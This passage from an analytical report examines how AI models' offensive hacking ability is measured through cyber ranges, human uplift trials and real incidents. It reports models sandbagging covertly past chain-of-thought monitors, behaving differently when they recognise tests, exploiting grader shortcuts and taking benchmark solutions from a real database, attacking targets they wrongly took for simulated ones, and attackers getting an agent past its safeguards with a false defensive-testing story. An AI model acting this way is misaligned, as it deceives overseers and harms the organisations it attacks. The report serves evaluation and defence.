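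Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a similar distinction in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the results a significant step up, but warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

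However, Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Zero Energy may have been better protected than many real networks, so a model could do a great deal of damage without being able to breach the best-defended organisations. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because he expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027.

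AISI did not measure how often the models would succeed against ordinary companies, so Haigh's estimate rests on expert judgement. To measure that rate, testers would need several ranges that represent typical networks, including badly maintained ones, and would need to know how common each type of network is. A single range, however realistic, can show that an attack is possible under its conditions, but not what proportion of companies are vulnerable to that attack.

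### Evidence from outside the institute

Other organisations also test whole attacks. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra included CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attack scenarios that tests whether a model can plan an operation, adapt as circumstances change and recover when a step fails. These abilities distinguish runs that finish The Last Ones from runs that stop halfway. Results from more than one designer are valuable because each range reflects its designers' assumptions about networks, and a model might do well on one designer's networks but badly on another's.

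The July break-in at Hugging Face took place on a real network that nobody had prepared for a test. It shows that models could carry out a multi-stage attack outside a simulation even before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But a single incident doesn't show how often similar attempts would fail, and Hugging Face's defences may have been stronger or weaker than a typical company's.

Other real attacks are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran most of the operation, or that a skilled criminal used a model only to write a few emails.

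## How much do models help human attackers?

Cyber ranges show what a model can do alone, but many attackers are people who use a model for part of the work. Measuring how much the model helps them requires human participants.

### How a controlled trial works

The most reliable method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers might recruit 200 beginners, let a random half use an AI system, and give the others only ordinary internet access. Everyone then attempts the same attack on an isolated network. If participants chose their own group, the keenest might choose AI, and their better results wouldn't show that the model had helped.

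Researchers can record how many people complete the attack, how long they take and which stages they reach. Recording the stages is useful when hardly anyone finishes, as it is on a cyber range.

Absolute uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Relative uplift is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, the absolute uplift is 15 percentage points and the relative uplift is 1.75. A rise from 1% to 4% is an absolute uplift of only 3 points, but it would quadruple the number of successful attacks if everything else stayed the same. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) advises developers to publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and both together, along with the uplift ratio and its margin of error.

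The word "uplift" does not always refer to a trial of this kind. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, is a benchmark that tests whether models will help with eight attack tasks, each broken into innocent-looking steps.

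### Choosing whom to compare

Criminals don't volunteer for experiments, so researchers have to use students and security professionals instead. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in various fields, and several doubted that their participants or tasks were realistic enough. One interviewee expected a person who had never used AI to gain little from it, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning how to use it.

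A trial's result applies only to the kind of attacker its participants represent. Novices often score near zero without a model, so a model could raise their scores a lot. Experts may solve an easy task without help, so measuring uplift among them requires harder tasks.

The comparison group is just as important. Zhang notes that studies need a shared baseline to be comparable, and that this is hard to establish. If the comparison group may use last year's AI, the trial measures only what the new model adds to the old one. Suppose novices start with a 20% success rate and each new model raises the rate by a fifth, so that the first brings it to 24%. Each gain would look small, but after five models the rate would be about 50%. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem.

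### Why trials need so many people

In an illustrative trial, 20% of novices complete an attack with a search engine, and researchers want to be able to detect a model that raises this to 35%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of people they need in each group is roughly

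n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ is the rate with it. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 135

The trial therefore needs about 270 people, or 135 in each group. Detecting a rise half as large, to 27.5%, would take about 500 in each group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would increase the original 135 in each group to about 230.

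Cheating in the comparison group further increases the number of participants needed. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used the model, that group's success rate would rise to 23%. The measured uplift would shrink from 15 percentage points to 12, and the researchers would need about 220 people in each group.

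Few studies are this large. Those that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. If each of 270 people spent eight hours on the attack, the trial would take 2,160 hours of participants' time to answer one question about one model, one type of attacker and one target. When a new model comes out, researchers can rerun a benchmark overnight, but for a trial they have to recruit new people. The model can also change during a study. While designing a cybersecurity trial, one interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed.

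### What the trials found

At least two published studies have compared how groups of people attack systems with and without a model. Neither used a model that is current in December 2026.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Meta's Llama 3 405B helped 62 volunteers from the company's staff with hacking challenges. Half were offensive security experts, and half had technical jobs outside security. Each person spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the search engine and the model. The challenges had four phases, from reconnaissance to gaining higher privileges.

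Participants worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so this was not a randomised trial. They may have done better in the second hour because of what they learned in the first, which would exaggerate the uplift. But some were short of time by then, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have the opposite effect. Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift and acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. One participant judged the model to be "as bad as I am", and no novice completed every phase, even with the model.

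The larger study was a true randomised trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks. Half had AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

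| Effect of having the model | Novices | More skilled participants |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed (Wan and colleagues) | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Time per phase (Wan and colleagues) | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| Completion of the easiest attack (Aguirre and colleagues) | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge (Aguirre and colleagues) | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

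In both studies, novices seemed to gain more than skilled people, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. In the RAND trial, almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The model helped novices most with the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

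A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the uplift was zero. If 20% of novices would have completed the easiest attack without AI, researchers would need about 96 novices in each group to detect an 18-point rise. The trial's AI group had only about 78 people, including the technical participants.

The speed figures warrant even more caution because they cover only the people who finished. If the model helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, including their times would make the model's effect on speed look smaller.

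The trial also left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, and about one in five of everyone with access had to follow up at least three times. The results therefore reflect what an ordinary customer could get from those models. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed might have gained more.

Other studies come close to measuring uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared their results on five challenges with those of 29 earlier contestants who had not used the same AI tool. With only one participant, the tool's effect can't be separated from that person's talent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave people an AI assistant during a live contest and ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges. It mainly compared assisted people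 with AI working alone. There may also be unpublished trials, since three of the 16 studies that Paskov's interviewees described were unlikely to be released, for commercial or security reasons.

### The same challenges without the participants

RAND's trial was out of date before its results appeared in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models available in April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants in the trial had eight hours.

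The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only slightly, to get around stalled processes. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that both novices and technical people had failed to complete using 2025 chatbots.

This is probably right, but it isn't a second trial, because no novices took part. The researchers also knew that the challenges had solutions, which might have kept them going when a beginner would have quit. They replaced chatbots with an agent and older models with newer ones at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. In one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every attempt began from a clean system.

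Even so, the retest changes what a future trial should measure. When the model can do the whole attack, a novice's hacking skill hardly matters, and the remaining obstacles are installing the agent, getting it to comply and choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by December the Astra models had solved a much harder network without human help, but no published trial has tested what ordinary people can achieve with them.

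### Evidence from real attacks

Until 2025, most documented misuse of language models was fairly modest, such as translating, researching targets and writing phishing messages, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites documented use by Forest Blizzard, a state hacking group, as proof that AI already has a place in cyber conflict. The documented use does not prove that AI made the group's attacks succeed more often.

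The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The company named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. The attackers built a system around Anthropic's coding agent and got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model then searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted stolen data, while human operators stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

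Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company was well placed to see what the agent did because the attackers used its product, but the percentage is still its own estimate. The figure also measures labour rather than uplift. If people did only 10–20% of the usual work and nothing else limited them, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check the agent's output, which exaggerated findings and sometimes included invented results.

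It is less clear whether the model let the group do anything new. Outside analysts stressed that most of the group's tools were open source and not very sophisticated, and that the novelty was in how the attackers coordinated them and in the volume of work. A state agency could probably have broken into the same organisations without the model by using more staff.

Woodward and Rogoyski find that the AI campaigns observed by the time they wrote had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The Jakarta Post described later attacks on government bodies as AI-assisted, but this adds little because the label doesn't identify the attacker or the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI has launched an effort called Countershift against AI cyber-attacks. This suggests that investigators take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how much difference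 the models make.

### Why incidents don't measure uplift

None of these cases has a comparison group, so an investigator could correctly call an attack AI-assisted even if a search engine would have helped the attacker just as much.

A sudden change in access to a model could allow a rough comparison of attacks with and without it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after an American export order. If attackers had depended on them, attacks should have fallen, unless the attackers switched to other models. Anthropic's own count of misuse of the two models would have fallen in any case, because nobody could use them.

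Investigators also see only some of the attacks. A developer can monitor its own service but not an open-weight model on a criminal's computer. The NCSC observed in March that AI models tended to attack in ways that were easy to detect, so stealthier attacks may be underrepresented among known cases. Better detection can also exaggerate a rise in attacks. If AI-assisted attacks rose from 100 to 150 a year while the share that investigators noticed rose from 20% to 40%, the number of known attacks would triple, from 20 to 60.

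The organisations that report attacks have their own interests. A developer that exposes a campaign shows that its monitoring works, but also advertises how capable its model is. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' warnings about dangerous models partly serve to attract attention and investment. A developer might also prefer to keep an embarrassing case quiet. These motives are a good reason to want evidence from others, though they don't make Anthropic's account false. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking misuse of models to malicious activity, which would let outsiders check whether the two rise together.

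### What trials miss

Real attacks still provide evidence that trials can't. State espionage teams won't take part in a RAND study, and a volunteer with a chatbot and eight hours is a poor substitute for one. GTG-1002 had the motivation and organisation to build its own system around a model, and it got past the safeguards with a false story. The incident also exposed a practical weakness, since the model invented results that the attackers had to deal with while working against real organisations.

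Trials can test only a few routes of attack, so finding no uplift on those routes doesn't rule it out on others. Attackers can try anything, so an incident can reveal a route that no researcher thought to test. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a method works outside a laboratory.

An average can also hide the few people whom a model helps enough to make them dangerous. If a hypothetical model turned one novice in a hundred into a capable attacker and did nothing for the rest, a trial with 78 people in its AI group would have a 46% chance (0.99⁷⁸) of including no such person. Even if it included one, a single success wouldn't be statistically significant. Yet among 100,000 novices willing to try, the same model would produce about 1,000 new attackers.

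## When do test results mislead?

If a model makes one novice in a hundred dangerous, a trial too small to include such a novice will make the model look safer than it is. Other flaws make a model look more dangerous than it is, and some can have either effect.

### Too little effort

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts, training and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. If testers do too little of it, the model's score will be too low.

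Two September 2026 assessments of GPT-6 Astra produced very different results. Irregular tested the model without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave it web access, the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 helper agents to direct. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Differences in testing effort may not fully explain the gap, because the targets may also have differed in difficulty. Still, anyone who saw only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

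A larger token budget usually raises scores, and AISI finds that recent models gain the most from it. A fixed limit therefore understates new models' abilities more than old ones' and makes progress look slower than it is. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. GPT-5.5, for instance, produced its only complete exploit on ExploitBench when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. AISI runs its time-horizon tests with a simple scaffold and acknowledges that this lowers success rates.

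A model's average success rate can understate what it can do with repeated attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average but solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved 6 at least once. The average matters more if an attacker has only one chance, and the number of scenarios solved matters more if the attacker can keep trying.

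More attempts don't help indefinitely, because some failures aren't due to chance. Astra solved 88.0% of the 262 reverse-engineering tasks in SRE-Bench in one attempt. After four attempts, about two tasks remained unsolved, presumably because Astra couldn't do them. If every failure had been due to chance, four attempts would have left about 0.12⁴, or 0.02%, of the tasks unsolved, which is less than one task. A score based on several attempts can also make a model look more reliable than it is if readers take it for a single-attempt score. OpenAI reported 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, giving full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded.

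The effect of human steering is harder to determine. In OpenAI's browser test, experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they couldn't offer ideas. OpenAI explains that a researcher would ordinarily point an agent at a promising part of the code and stop it from following dead ends. Help Net Security notes that, on the Zero Energy range, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

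Outside testers also often have very little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A state agency could spend months learning how to get the best performance from the same model.

### Small samples

Chance can raise or lower a score, and the effect can be large with only ten or twelve runs. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are plausible given the result, allowing up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

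When every run succeeds, the calculation is short. If a model's true success rate is p, it will succeed in twelve runs out of twelve with probability p¹². The lower end of the interval is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper end is the success rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times.

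| Result | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges | 0 of 7 | 0% to 41% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, their totals would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI cites the newer version as an example of a model improving without a new release. Cooling Tower is better evidence of this than the difference in successes, because only the newer version finished it.

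The last row records seven failures and no successes for Astra on the hardest targets. That result is compatible with a success rate of two in five on challenges of that kind, so it doesn't prove that Astra can't break them.

These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs under the same conditions. All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on one network, with the same misconfigured router. As evidence about company networks in general, they are closer to one observation than to twelve, and the exact interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. AISI also designed the network itself, whereas even that interval assumes a network picked at random from all company networks. Running a model once on each of ten different networks would reveal more about companies in general than running it a hundred times on one.

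AISI partly accounts for the choice of tasks in its time-horizon estimates. It repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the runs from its results, so the error bands reflect which tasks happened to be in the set as well as how the model did on them. However, resampling can't account for kinds of tasks that are missing from the set.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually look for signs of it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

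Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. His prediction is consistent with the trend but goes beyond the evidence.

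A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly affects tests of propensity. A model that keeps to its task because it suspects a test may not do so in ordinary use, so Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. AISI pointed out that a test could also make Astra look worse than it is, if Astra attacks forbidden targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are simulated. But AISI also noted that in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked targets without permission. A tester can't correct the result in either direction without knowing what the model would do if it saw no sign of a test.

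A capability test is less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, because recognising the test doesn't give the model the skill to write an exploit. It may help a little, since the model can then expect a solution, which test puzzles normally have, whereas a real system may have no usable flaw.

Tests built from real work are meant to give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and let Astra take the final turn in each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra's rate is far below Apollo's figures, although the two organisations used different tasks and measures. On the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is somewhat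 reassuring, but OpenAI could only exclude tasks where a model wrote down its awareness, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning than Sol.

Another advantage of tests on real software is that finding a real flaw is evidence of skill whether or not the model thought someone was testing it. In November, for example, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that earlier AI testing had missed. But if a model finds nothing, testers can't rule out that it held back.

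### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which is called sandbagging, would get a score that understates its capability. OpenAI's test of dangerous knowledge showed that Astra can sandbag when told to. Its sandbagging is also much harder to detect than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly every time. On a software engineering test, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging, and the first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

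Evidence that models sandbag without being told to is much weaker. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of it in biology, where its scores on some of OpenAI's tests fell slightly but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Sandbagging would explain this pattern, but so would differences between the tests or more frequent refusals. OpenAI attributed the biggest swings in the previous model's biology scores mostly to safety training.

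The cyber results also seem inconsistent. According to thezvi, Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the newer model was nearly three times as fast on AISI's range. The two organisations may have measured different skills. A model trying to hide its hacking ability would also have had little reason to solve AISI's hardest range in every completed run, which is evidence against wholesale sandbagging on cyber tests but doesn't rule out a model that holds back selectively.

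### Cheating

Cheating usually inflates a score, because the model gets credit for a skill it didn't use. The worst known case is the July intrusion, in which, by OpenAI's account, its models took the solutions to ExploitGym from Hugging Face's production database. In a milder case, one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions saved during training worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting on the test machine included "single_true".

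Testers can take away a model's opportunity to use shortcuts. The newer version of ExploitGym keeps the model offline and doesn't let it install software during a run. Testers can also check how the model got its answer. ExploitGym uses an AI judge for this, and without the judge, GPT-5.5's score in the original study would have been 75% higher.

Automatic graders can miss shortcuts. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser engines, couldn't reliably distinguish between a model triggering the assigned flaw and triggering another one. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the faulty code stops the attack. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw from memory and used that one to run its code. OpenAI cites this as a reason to think contamination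 inflated Astra's score on the benchmark.

Strict grading understates hacking ability because it gives no credit for successful attacks that take an unintended route. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a valid answer to ExploitGym, but it was better evidence of hacking ability than most correct answers. Testers should publish both the number of intended solutions and the number of successful attacks by any route. OpenAI now uses decoys to test separately how a model behaves when it can't solve a problem honestly.

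### From the laboratory to the world

Even a score with none of these errors measures success only under test conditions. In a statement quoted by Mathur, AISI says a real attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the defenders, among other things.

Safeguards limit who can use the tested ability, but they can weaken. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted customer's account or split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several sessions. OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Diario TI reports that the NCSC expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

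Test results can also mislead readers who ignore attackers' incentives. A gang with a stolen password has no reason to pay for a zero-day, so a test of exploit writing may measure a skill that many criminals rarely need. Whether criminals would use a model for a whole attack depends on the cost per success. Suppose one attempt in ten gains initial access and one in five of those escapes detection, so that 2% succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, the fifty attempts needed for one expected success would cost $8,400, though the total would probably be lower because many attempts would fail early. The gang would have other expenses, but if it expected a ransom of $1 million, it could profit even if 98% of its attempts failed.

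Those who think tests overstate the danger can point out that AISI's ranges have no defenders. Their best evidence about well-protected systems is that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. They can also argue that testers make a model's work easier by giving it source code, debugging tools and a clear goal, which an intruder may not have.

Tests may understate the danger. Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported. Experts have underestimated the models too. According to Diario TI, the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy without finding a complete route to the goal, and both Astra models then found one. AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for errors in a staging copy of their own research platform, and found a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.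 The staff knew the platform and worked alongside the models, so this wasn't an attack, but it shows that the skill carries over to a system that wasn't built as a test. Astra's exploit for the official browser release is stronger evidence. The first result was doubtful because protections were missing, but those protections delayed the model by only 12 hours.

Tests can overstate how often an attack would succeed and still understate what a model can do. The evidence that they understate ability is stronger, because some of it comes from real software and a real intrusion. Test scores probably overstate how often a single attempt would succeed against a company with a good security team. But attackers can choose their victims, whereas a model in a test has to attack the network it is given.

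## How do results change what a developer does?

A developer has to decide what to do with a model before anyone can be sure how much its test results mean. OpenAI faced this decision repeatedly in 2026 and usually took precautions before settling how capable the model was.

### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in that category. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

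On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra where stricter security requirements were not yet met, such as isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

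OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but after the provisional finding in August, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of the new rules. It formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient, and began releasing the model two days later. The provisional finding therefore changed more than the formal one did. Putting safeguards in place before the formal classification makes sense for a company that wants to avoid working with a dangerous model unprotected, but it also meant that OpenAI never had to make the formal finding while its safeguards were inadequate.

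### What separated Critical from High

OpenAI's evidence included the expert-led tests, in which Astra broke a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally, such as programs that open files or filter network traffic. All but one of the flaws in these challenges are zero-days.

Later in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and kept it at High. Its scores help to show what set Astra apart.

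| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-bench Pro) | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |

Astra led on every test, but on SEC-bench Pro it was only about six points ahead of a model at High. Its lead on Sandbox Bench was much larger. The Sandbox Bench result also bears on whether Astra can break "many" systems, as the definition of Critical requires, because ten programs are a broader sample than one browser and one operating system. It doesn't show that the programs were hardened or critical. OpenAI's own network has further layers of protection around such software, so a model that broke one program would still be confined.

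### Does Irregular's finding contradict OpenAI's?

OpenAI concluded in its system card that Astra could develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The card also includes Irregular's conclusion that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

The two conclusions conflict only if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean the same thing, and neither company defines its term. Their browser tests show how much protection can vary for one kind of target, since Astra had to escape the sandbox in OpenAI's test but not in Irregular's. Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which Astra failed, may have been harder still, but outsiders can't compare the targets because both companies withhold their names.

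The companies probably used different definitions as well as different tests. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by breaking many hardened systems, even if it fails against the best protected ones. If "hardened" meant "protected as well as anybody knows how", Irregular's evidence could put Astra below the threshold, but that definition would exclude an up-to-date browser with its standard defences. OpenAI's reading is more useful because most people rely on the official releases of ordinary products, and an attacker who can break those has little need to break anything harder.

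The determination still depends heavily on tests that OpenAI ran itself, on targets it chose. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the details, because some of the flaws may remain unpatched. The determination is more credible than a claim of safety would have been, because it delayed OpenAI's own product, although a reputation for dangerous capabilities can also attract customers.

### How OpenAI tests its safeguards

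Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra could cause severe harm, its case for releasing the model depended on the safeguards. OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers, restricted access and action against suspicious accounts, and tests some of these layers separately.

OpenAI tested refusals by running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on each model with the other safeguards off. Other AI models wrote the prompts, under instructions from OpenAI to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to check whether Astra had learned more than to recognise particular tricks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favour, because the prompts were written to beat its predecessors.

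A refusal rate of 91.5% also sounds safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten prompts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore ran another test in which the attacking models adapted their prompts during a conversation, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. One harmful answer would rarely be enough for a whole attack, but it might supply the step the attacker was stuck on.

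Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as harmless and dangerous, are a second safeguard. A fast classifier checks each conversation for sensitive subjects and passes anything suspicious to a slower model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity and can hold back an answer while it checks whether the content is harmful.

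Four private organisations then tried to break the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary customer wouldn't know. OpenAI judges a jailbreak by both how much forbidden help it obtains and how much of the model's skill remains. Because a convoluted jailbreak prompt can make a model worse at hacking, testers run the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to see whether it can still write exploits.

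None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added protections against them. One part of those searches used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI expects that some widely reusable jailbreaks will always exist, and it aims to make them hard to find rather than eliminate them all. The tests support that aim, but they can't show how long a patient attacker would need to find one.

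### The cost to defenders

The vendor of the freight company's gateway might want a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a reported flaw is real before interrupting its customers with an urgent patch. By default, Astra would almost certainly refuse to write one.

OpenAI has responded with Daybreak, a programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI says that the Blue tier suits most defenders and that the Red tier gives access to models specially trained to find flaws, validate exploits and test security. The table shows the share of requests that two general models completed with and without Blue access.

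| Request | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI regards this as evidence that Blue doesn't remove every restriction.

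These figures show how much a defender loses without approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, not just OpenAI's. At Astra's launch, even approved defenders had to wait for Blue access because OpenAI began with a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the safeguards could interrupt work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

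Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI tried to offset some of this cost with $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access. It planned for defenders to use the subsidy over six months. American organisations with few security staff, such as utilities, community banks and volunteer software projects, got priority, while small companies elsewhere had to wait.

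Completion rates measure how useful Daybreak is to approved users, but not how well the vetting keeps criminals out. The vetting is harder to test because a criminal may lie about their work or take over an honest user's account. OpenAI requires individuals to turn on stronger account security before they can use Blue.

### Anthropic and Google

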